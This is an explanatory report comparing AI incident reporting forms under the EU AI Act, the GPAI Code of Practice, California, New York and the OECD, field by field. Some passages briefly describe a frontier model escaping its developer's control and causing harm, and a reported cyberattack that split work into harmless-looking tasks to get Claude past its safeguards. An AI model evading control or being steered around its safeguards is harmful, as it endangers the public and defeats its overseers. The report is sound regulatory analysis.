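# AI incident reporting forms compared field by field: the EU, California, New York and the OECD

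## What the five instruments are and how forms can be compared

In an AI incident report, a company tells a public authority that one of its AI systems has caused serious harm or come close to doing so. Aviation, medicine and other safety-critical industries have had such reports for decades. AI incident reports are newer, and several authorities have written their own versions at roughly the same time.

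This report compares five instruments. Two come from the European Union's AI Act. One is a form for high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates strictly because of their use, for example in hiring, credit or critical infrastructure. The other is a report for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning very capable models that people can use for many tasks. California and New York each have a law about the developers of the most powerful models, and each law includes an incident report. The fifth instrument is a voluntary list of criteria from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris. A company that must file more than one of these reports needs to know which answers it can reuse, and an authority that wants to count incidents across borders needs to know which answers are equivalent.

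### Why authorities collect reports, and why one event can need several

The stated reasons for incident reporting overlap but are not identical. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice gives four aims for the high-risk form: early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. In the findings that open the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the legislature says it wants officials to learn promptly of ongoing and emerging risks, and to be able to keep watch if models develop capabilities that threaten the public. California wants standardised disclosures because developers' voluntary ones have been uneven, according to the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of Cal OES, the state's Office of Emergency Services. For the OECD, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) argues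 that countries can learn from harms that happened elsewhere and prevent repeats, and that aligning the reports after each country has built its own scheme would be costly.

These aims probably explain much of the difference between the forms. An emergency office needs a few facts quickly, while an analyst looking for patterns across thousands of cases needs fixed categories and can wait for them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, lists seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ, starting with policy goal. The others include who submits and receives reports, what type of incident they cover, and how the authority enforces reporting.

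Suppose that in 2028 a San Francisco company sells a system for ranking emergency calls, built on a frontier model it trained itself. The company loses control of the model in Lyon, and a caller dies as a result. The EU treats systems that rank emergency calls as high-risk, so the company must report on the system. If the model also counts as one with systemic risk, the company must report on the model too. Loss of control that causes a death is reportable in both California and New York, and New York's law applies if the model is in use in the state, even if the harm occurs elsewhere. Anyone could also describe the death in the OECD's format.

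No rule lets one of these reports stand in for all the others, and the exemptions that exist cover only overlaps within the EU or within the United States. The duties in the New York State Senate text apply in addition to those under any other law, though the state can accept compliance with a federal rule that it has designated as equivalent. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, certain providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law need to report only violations of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives the example of finance, where firms already report major IT incidents under a separate regulation, so they would still need to file an AI Act report for a discriminatory loan decision but not for a system outage.

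### The five instruments

In the table, the Article 73 form is the Commission's template for incidents with high-risk systems, which it published as a draft in September 2025. The Code report is named after the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Commitment 9 describes what a provider should report. The table is current as of October 2026.

| Instrument | Who reports | To whom | About what kind of AI | Status |
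|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 form | Provider | National market surveillance authority; for some providers, the AI Office | High-risk AI systems | Legal duty |
| Code report | Provider | AI Office | General-purpose models with systemic risk | A way of showing compliance |
| California report | Frontier developer | Cal OES | Frontier models | Legal duty |
| New York report | Frontier developer | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Legal duty from 1 January 2027 |
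| OECD framework | Anyone | Any authority that adopts it | Any AI system | Voluntary |

A market surveillance authority is the national body that polices products on a member state's market. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of these models to report serious incidents, and the Code report's set of fields is one way to meet that requirement, but not the only one. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the template of 4 November 2025 as a means of demonstrating compliance.

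Article 73, in the first row, has a start date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk start later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, Article 73 seems to apply to little or nothing. This is an inference from reading the two provisions together, though Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also tells companies that the high-risk obligations take effect on the later dates.

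In both American states members of the public may report as well, through the mechanism that developers use. Only developers have to.

### Providers, deployers and frontier developers

EU law identifies the reporter mainly by its role in the market. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and brings it to market or into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If an employer buys software to rank job applicants, the employer is the deployer and the company whose name is on the software is the provider, even if a contractor wrote it.

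Under the American laws, whether a developer must report depends on the models it has trained. New York defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, meaning a broadly capable model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. California also uses a compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

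The two approaches cover different companies. A laboratory that trains a very large model and keeps it in-house is already a frontier developer in New York but may not yet be a provider of that model in the EU. A start-up that trains no models and sells a recruitment tool built on another firm's is a provider in the EU but has no reporting duty in California or New York.

### The system and the model inside it

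The EU has separate forms for AI systems and AI models. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. People use it through a system, which combines a model with an interface, instructions, filters and connections to other software. One model can be part of thousands of systems from different companies.

Article 73 covers AI systems. A&O Shearman point out that the Commission's draft guidance on it does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk or the reporting duties attached to them, because those fall under Article 55. If a recruitment tool uses such a model, a single harm can therefore lead to two EU reports, one from the company that sold the tool and one from the company that trained the model.

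The Omnibus changes who receives the report when one company made both the model and the system. The AI Office now exclusively supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and products under EU safety law. Providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises send their incident reports to it, and it passes the relevant information to the national authority where the provider is based. In the emergency-call example, both EU reports would therefore go to the AI Office, on two different templates.

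The vocabulary does not carry over to the United States. New York defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system, with varying autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The EU uses almost the same words to define an "AI system", so the two laws cannot be matched by looking for the word "model".

### Fields and four grades of match

A field is one item of information on a reporting form, such as the date of the incident. A crosswalk is a table that shows which fields in one form correspond to which fields in another, and how closely.

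Two fields with the same name can collect answers that aren't interchangeable, because a field also has a definition, a format (a date, a tick-box, open text) and sometimes a list of allowed values. The OECD's "Severity" criterion, for example, is a choice from a list: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster or other. Another form could have a "Severity" field that takes a number from one to five, or one that uses the OECD's exact list but reserves "serious incident" for the harms in the AI Act's legal definition of that term.

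Four grades of match are enough to describe most pairs of fields, and the date of the incident can illustrate all of them.

A match is exact when a person can copy the answer from one form into the other unchanged. For example, the California statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) both list the date of the critical safety incident as their first item, in identical words. "Critical safety incident" is the term for the events that frontier developers must report. This grade is based on the wording of the statutes, which specify no format for the date. If one state's portal required only the day and the other required the day and hour, the match would drop a grade.

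A partial match means that the fields overlap, but an answer to one may need changing to fit the other. The OECD criterion, for example, is "Date of first known occurrence". If an event happens only once, that is also the date to report to New York. But if a model first escapes its developer's control in February, hurting nobody, and then injures someone in May, the OECD date would be in February. New York's would arguably be in May, because loss of control is a critical safety incident there only when it causes death or injury. The OECD date is also optional, so there may be no answer to copy into the New York report.

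The third grade is for information that has no field of its own and would appear only in free text. Incident forms seldom leave out the date, so an example of a missing date field has to come from a related document. When a national authority suspects that a company supervised by the AI Office has broken the AI Act, it can ask the AI Office to step in. The Omnibus lists what the request must contain: the company's name, a description of the facts, the provisions at issue, the reasons for suspicion and the name of the authority. There is no separate item for a date. If the authority gives one, it will be somewhere in the description, and a program that sorts cases by date may miss it.

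Last, a field can be absent, meaning that the document has no natural place for the information. For example, large frontier developers in California also send Cal OES periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. These summaries go through the same portal as incident reports, but they have no place for an incident date because they describe risks.

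The grades apply to blank forms, not to completed reports, which may contain more or less information than the form suggests. A grade can also depend on which form's data is being converted to the other's, because a person can shorten a date and hour to a date but cannot recover the hour from the date. Free text will matter a great deal in any crosswalk between these instruments, because the OECD framework has 29 criteria while each of the two state statutes lists only four items, one of which is a short statement describing the incident.

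### Form, trigger and deadline

Reporting requirements have three parts, and any one of them can differ between instruments while the others are the same. The form is the set of fields. The trigger is the legal test that decides whether a company must report an event. The deadline is the time the company has to report, counted from a starting point such as the moment it became aware of the incident.

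California and New York have the same four report items and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the same definition of catastrophic risk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives their deadlines as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The two EU instruments cover different kinds of AI and have separate templates, but both allow ten days after a death, according to the text of the EU AI Act and the summary in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The OECD's definition of an AI incident names much the same kinds of harm as the EU's definition of a serious incident, but the OECD framework has no deadline.

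Two deadlines of equal length can end on different days if they start from different events. California and the EU's general rule for high-risk systems both allow 15 days. In California, the developer counts from when it discovers the incident (Mayer Brown, 2025). In the EU, the count starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it, so one could argue that a customer's knowledge can start the provider's 15 days. The California State Assembly analysis gives the period as 15 days from the incident itself. That is probably loose wording, but read literally, it could mean that the deadline passes before the developer discovers the incident.

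## The EU form for high-risk AI systems

Article 73 of the AI Act sets deadlines for reporting a serious incident but does not list what a report must contain. That list comes from the European Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (version 1.0.0). The template has five sections: administrative information, information about the AI system, information about the incident, the provider's analysis, and general comments.

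Contact details take up much of the form. It has 47 blanks for the names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses of four parties: the provider, its authorised representative (a person or company in the EU that acts on its behalf), anyone else who submits the report, and the person who first reported the incident. Few reports would need all 47 blanks. Whoever submits the report describes what happened in a single free-text box.

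### Report types and harm boxes

The administrative section starts with the name of the market surveillance authority and the reference number that the authority has given the incident. The provider then chooses one of five report types:

- initial
- follow-up
- combined initial and final
- final (reportable incident)
- final (non-reportable incident)

Article 73 mentions only two stages, an incomplete initial report and a complete one. The form's extra report types help a provider that has to report before it knows whether the incident qualifies. For example, a disruption of critical infrastructure is a serious incident only if it is irreversible, and the provider has just two days to report it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* advises providers to send an initial report if they are still unsure. If engineers later restore the service, the provider can close the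 case as non-reportable and explain why in a dedicated field. An authority that counts initial reports will therefore overcount serious incidents. The form has a field for the date when the next report is expected, but neither the form nor Article 73 sets a deadline for the final report.

The form uses the label "Final (Reportable incident)" in Section 1 but "Final (Serious incident)" in Section 4. The two mean the same thing here because Article 73 covers only serious incidents, but a program that matches fields by their labels could treat them as different.

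Next come eight boxes for the kind of harm:

- death
- harm to health
- disrupted management of critical infrastructure
- disrupted operation of critical infrastructure
- breach of EU legal duties meant to protect fundamental rights
- harm to property
- harm to the environment
- all other reportable incidents

The first seven boxes follow the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), but they split up harms that the Act groups together. Some of this is useful. For example, death and serious harm to health are a single item in the definition but have different deadlines, and an authority can see from the boxes which one is being reported. The boxes also leave out the definition's qualifiers. A provider that read only the form might tick "harm to property" for minor damage, although the Act covers only serious harm.

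The eighth box has no counterpart in the definition. A provider might be tempted to use it for a "widespread infringement", which has no box of its own. A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests across borders. Such a breach qualifies if the people affected live in at least two member states other than the one where it took place or the company is based. It also qualifies if the same operator commits the same kind of breach in at least three member states at once. The Act gives providers two days to report a widespread infringement, its shortest deadline, which otherwise applies only to critical infrastructure.

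The form may lack a box for widespread infringements because of how the European Commission reads Article 73 in the draft guidance. On that reading, a widespread infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident, so one of the first seven boxes should always fit. But the authority still couldn't tell from the boxes that the two-day limit applied. Suppose a hiring system rejects women in four countries, and this counts as a widespread infringement. The provider would tick the fundamental-rights box, as it would if the system did the same in only one country and the limit were 15 days. The form also has no field for the member states affected, so the provider would have to list them in the free-text description.

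### Dates without times

The form has separate date fields for submission, the start and end of the incident, its detection, the provider's awareness that it was reportable, and the next report. The detection field is labeled "Date and time of detection", but its format, YYYY-MM-DD, leaves no room for a time.

The missing hour will seldom matter for the provider's own deadline, because the Act counts its deadlines in days. It matters more for deployers. In the draft guidance, the European Commission proposes that a deployer should tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours, and can treat the provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. The deployer then takes on the provider's reporting duties. If a deployer finds a problem on Monday and writes to the provider on Tuesday, the gap could be a few minutes or almost 48 hours, so the dates alone don't show whether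 the deployer was on time.

A more serious problem is that the awareness field, labelled "Manufacturer awareness date of reportability", records when the provider learned that an incident was reportable, while the Act counts the 15 days for reporting from when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident. Suppose a provider learns on 1 June that its hiring tool is rejecting every applicant from one ethnic group, and its lawyers conclude on 10 June that this is reportable. The date on the form would be 10 June, but the 15 days arguably began on 1 June. A provider that counted from the date on the form would give itself nine extra days.

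The form has no field for two other dates that matter under Article 73. One is the date the deployer became aware of the incident, which can also start the 15-day reporting period. The other is the date the provider established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider has to report immediately after that, even if most of the 15 days remain.

### Signs of a medical-device form

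The word "manufacturer" is odd here because the AI Act puts the reporting duty on providers. Other fields, in the section on the AI system, also seem to come from elsewhere. After the system's registration number in the EU database, its name and a description of its intended purpose, the provider enters a model, a catalogue or reference number, a serial number, a lot or batch number, a software version and a firmware version.

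The Commission probably adapted its form from the one medical device manufacturers use to report incidents in the EU. It doesn't acknowledge this on the template, but it says in a footnote to the draft guidance that a medical-device document inspired the list of serious health harms. It also repeatedly compares the AI Act's terms with those of the Medical Device Regulation in the guidance.

The form may suit medical devices better than most AI systems. A manufacturer can use a lot number to recall a faulty batch and leave the others in use, but a hiring tool that runs in the cloud has no batches. All its customers may receive the same update on the same day, so the software version is the most informative field.

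The "Model" field is also easy to misread. It sits next to the catalogue number, so it seems to mean a product model, as with a car, and not an AI model. The form has no field for a general-purpose model inside the system or for the company that trained it. If ten hiring tools from ten companies failed because of the same underlying model, an authority would have to find the connection in the free text. The EU database number would link only reports about the same tool.

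Providers of AI medical devices will rarely file a full report on this form. Article 73 requires them to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries and deaths. The European Commission's draft guidance names machinery, lifts and toys as products to which Article 73 applies, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since moved machinery to a part of the Act's annex where Article 73 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. That leaves fewer physical products for which the lot and firmware fields would be useful.

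### What happened, to how many people, and why

The free-text description has to cover what went wrong with the system, the effects, and the likely causality. The form marks the first two "if applicable", so a provider can report an incident even if the system worked as designed.

The field below the description is for the "estimated number of users affected". The user of a medical device may well be the person it injures, but with many high-risk AI systems they are different people. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 8,000 applicants for one employer, the user in the ordinary sense is the employer, or its five recruiters. One provider might enter 1, another 5 and a third 8,000, and nothing on the form would show which of them had misunderstood the field. In its draft guidance, the European Commission proposes that infringements of fundamental rights should be reportable only if they interfere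 with rights significantly and on a large scale. An authority would need to know how many people were harmed to apply that test.

The provider also states whether a professional user or someone else was operating the system at the time, and what remedial actions followed. The incident section ends with contact details for the initial reporter, and the provider's own findings go in the next section. The incident section may therefore be meant to record what a hospital, employer or other customer told the provider.

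The contents of the provider's analysis section depend on the stage of the report. In initial and follow-up reports, the provider gives its preliminary conclusions, any corrective or preventive action taken so far, and the further investigations it plans. In a final report on a serious incident, it describes the possible root causes and its conclusion. It also states whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate. If it has not reviewed the assessment, it must give a reason.

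The root-cause field is free text, with no list of causes such as faulty training data, a software bug or misuse by a customer. This is reasonable for a single investigation, where the facts may not fit any list. It is less helpful to an analyst counting how often faulty training data causes incidents, because someone has to read and sort each answer.

The form also has no question about whether the provider has preserved the evidence. Under the EU AI Act, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission's draft guidance gives software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as examples of such changes. A provider that has already installed a fix can mention it under corrective action, but does not have to state whether the old version still exists.

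The last section is a blank space for general comments, followed by a statement that submitting the report is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. This statement should make early reporting a little easier for providers that worry about admitting fault. The submitter must still affirm that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge.

### Reports already made under other laws

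Providers can record a report made under another law in only one entry, in the administrative section, where they name the recipient of the earlier report and the law that required it. The form has no field for that report's date or reference number, so the two authorities may need to contact each other to match their files.

The form gives very little space to overlapping reporting duties, though these could be common. The European Commission describes several in its draft guidance. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, a company sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the notification. Financial firms already file IT incident reports, which have standard templates and their own data glossary. A leak of personal data can also require a report under data protection law.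 The Commission promises to explain later how these duties fit with Article 73.

In its draft guidance, the Commission says that providers of AI in critical infrastructure need to report only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act, because the infrastructure sectors already have reporting duties under NIS2 and another directive. If the final guidance keeps this position, few providers will tick the form's two infrastructure boxes. The position also fits poorly with the draft's advice to send an initial report when a disruption may turn out to be irreversible.

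The exemption in Article 73 seems narrower than the Commission reads it. It applies to providers that are themselves subject to equivalent reporting duties. A small software company that sells a load-balancing system to an electricity grid may have no such duties, even though the grid operator does. Under the Act's wording, that company would still have to report a serious and irreversible disruption.

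### Incidents with several systems or several occurrences

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidance for assuming that each incident is a single occurrence caused by a single system. They are most concerned about AI agents, which can break a goal into steps and act without constant human involvement, and which increasingly interact with one another. They point to pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination, and to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when interacting trading systems wiped nearly a trillion dollars off market values within minutes. They also cite a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers split their work into tasks that looked harmless individually and used Anthropic's model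 Claude to carry them out.

The form supports the complaint that incident reporting focuses on single AI systems. It has space for one database number, one software version and one operator, but no field for other AI systems involved. If two companies' systems caused harm together, each company would file its own report. The authority could give both reports the same reference number, but only if it realised they were about the same event.

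The complaint about single occurrences applies less strongly to the form. The form takes a date range for the incident, so a provider can report harm that built up over months. The provider can also add new events in follow-up reports, but it can record the number of occurrences only in the description.

Some of the problem lies in the Act, which defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of "an AI system". The Commission quotes the OECD's broader definition, which covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems", in a footnote to the draft guidance. The Commission can explain how the Act applies when several systems interact, but it can't replace the Act's definition with the OECD's.

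Under the draft guidance's test, an incident or malfunction is causal if the harm would not have occurred without it, or would probably not have occurred. This works when two systems were both necessary for the harm, because each passes the test and each provider has to report. The test fails when so many systems contribute that removing any one of them would have made no difference. Each provider could then argue that its system wasn't a cause, and the authority might receive no report. The final guidance could fix this by treating a substantial contribution as enough.

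Some of the examples would probably fall outside Article 73 regardless of how the Commission worded its guidance. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* lists the eight areas that contain the Act's stand-alone high-risk uses. They include employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and neither fuel pricing nor share trading obviously belongs in any of the eight. Another scenario from Fernández Ashman and colleagues fits better. In it, someone feeds falsified data into networked AI systems that control a power grid, causing cascading outages.

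They also object that the draft offers no structured way for users, researchers or whistleblowers to report. The form does have an "Other" box for the submitter, but the fields that follow are for a company's registered name and a named contact. There is no option to stay anonymous, which gives a whistleblower good reason not to use the form.

### Draft status and starting date

The EU AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published drafts of the guidance and the form on 26 September 2025 and consulted on them until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). As of October 2026, the Commission does not seem to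 have published a final version of either document, so it is unclear whether it has accepted any of the criticism about multiple systems.

The draft guidance is unfinished. Several of its lists end in a bracketed ellipsis where more examples should go. A sentence meant to explain when a provider should contact a notified body (an organisation that checks whether products meet EU requirements) ends at a colon with nothing after it.

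Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published guidance on reporting serious incidents in its Guide 14. The summary on Mondaq covers who reports, by when and in what stages, and mentions no fields beyond those in the Commission's draft. According to the summary, a provider whose system operates in several member states has to report to the authorities in all of them. The form has space for only one authority, so the provider would probably have to complete a separate copy for each country.

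In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it kept its starting date. The Omnibus also amended Articles 72 and 75 but did not change the text of Article 73.

A provider asked for a report in October 2026 would have two good arguments for not filing one yet. The first is that Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed. The second comes from Article 111, which the Omnibus also amended. For most high-risk systems on the market before the new dates, the AI Act applies only if their design changes significantly after those dates. The Slovenian regulator, AKOS, also takes a broad view of the delay. Its *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* describes the legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed to 2027 or 2028.

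Article 111 will keep affecting the number of reports after 2027. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can sell more units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool that first went on sale in November 2027 might therefore never require an Article 73 report. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. In the first years of reporting, a low count could mean that most of the systems in use were too old to be covered.

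## The EU report for general-purpose models with systemic risk

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, when their duties under the AI Act began. The AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. Providers of high-risk AI systems probably don't have to file Article 73 reports until December 2027.

### From the Act to the template

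Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires a provider to track, document and report "relevant information" about serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024). The provider must report without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 does not explain what counts as relevant, so a provider could not tell from the article alone whether to include, for example, the prompts a user typed before the harm.

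Commitment 9 in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists nine items of information for companies that sign the Code to report. The Commission published a template with fields for these items on 4 November 2025, about four months after the Code came out.

Commitment 9 does not mention a template, so a signatory could presumably send the nine items in another format. Completing the template also does not settle whether the provider has complied with the Act. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised European standard, but the Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The nine items are a minimum, so it would be safer for a provider to include anything else important that it knows.

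### Companies that have not signed the Code

A company can sign one chapter of the Code without the others. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign any. Commitment 9 is in the chapter xAI signed, so xAI made the same incident-reporting commitment as a company that signed the whole Code.

Meta still has to report serious incidents with any of its models that have systemic risk, because Article 55 applies to every provider of such models. But it has no ready-made way to show that its reports are good enough. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard has to demonstrate an adequate alternative means of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

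The easiest alternative for a non-signatory is probably to fill in the Commission's template anyway. It could also defend a shorter report that leaves out, for example, the recommendation to the authorities, since the Act doesn't mention one. A report without corrective measures would be much harder to defend, because the Act names them.

When the European Commission published the Code, it promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. That promise has mattered more since enforcement began. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, and some of them asked how providers monitor their models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European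 Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A non-signatory that receives such a request has to explain its own method in full.

### The nine items

Measure 9.2 of the Code contains the list, and Measure 9.3 determines which items belong in the first report.

| Item | What the provider reports | First report? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dates | Start and end of the incident, or best approximations | Yes |
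| 2. Harm and victims | The resulting harm and the person or group affected | Yes |
| 3. Chain of events | The events that led to the incident, directly or indirectly | Yes |
| 4. Model | The model involved | Yes |
| 5. Evidence | A description of the available material on the model's involvement | Yes |
| 6. Response | What the provider has done or intends to do, if anything | Yes |
| 7. Recommendation | What the provider thinks the authorities should do, if anything | Yes |
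| 8. Root cause | The model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs and other factors behind them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around | May wait |
| 9. Patterns | Patterns from monitoring after release that are probably connected to the incident, such as data on near misses | May wait |

The chain of events (item 3) and the root cause (item 8) overlap, but a provider can often describe what happened before it knows why the model behaved as it did. For example, the chain of events might be that a model gave a user dangerous medical advice and the user followed it. The root cause might be that the model's safety training became less effective during a long conversation, and the provider may need weeks of tests to establish that. While the incident remains unresolved, the provider adds new information in intermediate reports. The final report has to cover all nine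 items.

The date item covers the start and end of the incident, but not the day the provider became aware of its model's involvement, which is when the Code's deadlines start to run. The AI Office therefore couldn't tell from the nine items alone whether a report was on time.

A product name will often be too vague for item 4. In the Code's glossary, "model" refers to the relevant version or versions, and one model can have versions with different tools or safeguards. If the incident involved a test version with its safeguards switched off, the report should identify that version and not just the model customers use.

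Item 5 requires a provider to describe its evidence but not to attach it. For example, a provider could write that it holds the full logs of 40 conversations. This keeps the first report short, and the AI Office still learns what it can ask for later. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and other information to show that it complies with Article 55.

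Items 6 and 7 include the words "if anything", so "nothing" is a valid answer to both. It may be an unwise answer to the item on the provider's response, because Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesperson, said in September 2026 that providers have to be precise about the measures they intend to take (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

The recommendation in item 7 is an unusual thing for a regulator to request from a company it regulates. A provider has an interest in recommending that the AI Office do nothing, but it may also be the first to know that other people are in danger. For example, if attackers have found a way past its safeguards that would probably work on other companies' models, the provider can recommend that the AI Office warn those companies.

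Item 8 works best when the model's output caused the harm, so it fits the theft of a model badly. The Code treats the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as a serious cybersecurity breach. If a thief copies the weights from a badly protected server, no model output led to the incident, and the provider would have to ignore the item's wording and describe the security failure.

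### What a blank field means

Signatories report the nine items "to the best of their knowledge". If they do not yet have some of the information, they must say so in the report rather than leave the item blank without explanation.

Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network and steal patient records. When the first report is due, the provider knows which account the criminal used and what the model produced, but not how many patients are affected or whether the criminal still has access. The provider should report what it knows without waiting for the hospital to finish its own investigation. It should give its best estimate of the start date and write that the end date and the number of patients are unknown.

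Providers can rely on the phrase when they have no answer yet, unless they have avoided looking for one. Measure 9.2 also requires signatories to investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents. Under Measure 9.1 they review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, so they could hardly claim not to know about a death that newspapers had linked to their model.

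Signatories also tell users and other companies about direct channels for reporting incidents to the provider or the authorities. The provider's own channel may be the most important for ordinary users. Help Net Security describes three tools at the AI Office: a general complaints tool that excludes the duties of model providers, a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider, and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model. None of these covers a member of the public who thinks a model provider has failed to report an incident.

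The level of detail in a report depends on the severity of the incident. A less severe incident probably allows shorter answers but still requires every item, because Commitment 9 has no shorter list for such incidents. The root cause might take a paragraph to explain for a brief incident with one victim and fifty pages for a large cyberattack. One of the Code's recitals mentions that smaller companies may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but Commitment 9 contains no exemption for them.

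A field can also be empty because of redaction. Signatories can redact an incident report only as far as other EU law requires. In Model Reports, the safety documents that signatories give the AI Office when they release a model, the Code allows redactions required by national security law, whether or not it is EU law. US secrecy rules might therefore justify a gap in an American company's Model Report but not in its incident report. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for a gap, since Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to treat what it receives as confidential.

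An empty field could mean that the provider does not know the answer, has nothing to report, is barred by law from disclosing the information, or thought the incident too minor to need more detail. The Code requires a note only in the first case, but an analyst comparing hundreds of reports would need one in all four.

### The template of November 2025

MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission issued the template in PDF and Word formats and said it would promote consistent and transparent reporting. Digital Policy Alert describes the fields as in line with Commitment 9. The law firm network act legal lists the nine items to report in the Code's order and almost in its words. None of these accounts mentions an item that the template drops or splits, but none goes through its layout field by field.

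The template probably adds some administrative fields. The Code's nine items do not include the company's name, a contact person, the date of the report or a reference number, and the AI Office could hardly process a report without the first two.

act legal hints at one omission. Because reports come in stages, it writes, "one would expect" the template to have a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This implies that the field is missing but does not say so outright, and neither MLex nor Digital Policy Alert mentions the point. The omission is plausible, because the stage is not among the Code's nine items and a template that followed them closely would leave it out. But a hint from one law firm network is thin evidence, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

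If a report has no field for its stage, the AI Office has to work out the stage from the contents. A report in which the root cause is still unknown is probably not final. But a provider that finds the cause within two days could cover all nine items in its first report, which would then look like a final one. The Article 73 form doesn't have this problem because the provider must choose a report type. A provider that uses the Code template can avoid it by writing the current report's stage and the previous report's date at the top.

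Latham & Watkins advises companies with both EU reporting duties to align their processes where possible. For the template, that would mean recording the report's stage and the date of awareness from the start, even if no field requires them.

### Several incidents in one report

If several similar serious incidents happen within the reporting period, signatories may include them all in the report on the first, as long as they meet its deadline. This saves work when hundreds of people use the same trick to get past a model's safeguards in one week.

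The Code does not define "similar", which matters because different harms have different deadlines. A provider might learn on 1 June that its model has seriously harmed someone's health, which it must report within 15 days, and on 5 June that the same flaw has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of a power grid, which it would normally have to report within two days. If the two incidents count as similar, the provider could argue that it has until the middle of June to report the grid failure. That would defeat the purpose of the short deadline, so it seems better to treat incidents with different deadlines as dissimilar.

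Grouping also makes the number of reports a poor measure of the number of incidents. One report might cover two incidents and another two hundred. None of the nine items is a count of incidents, so an analyst would have to find the number in the description of the harm or the chain of events. The provider also has to decide whether to give one pair of dates for the whole group or a pair for each incident.

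### Keeping records for five years

Signatories keep their documentation for at least five years, counted from the date of the document or the date of the incident, whichever is later. If an incident happens in June 2027 and an engineer writes a new analysis of it in March 2029, the provider keeps the analysis until at least March 2034.

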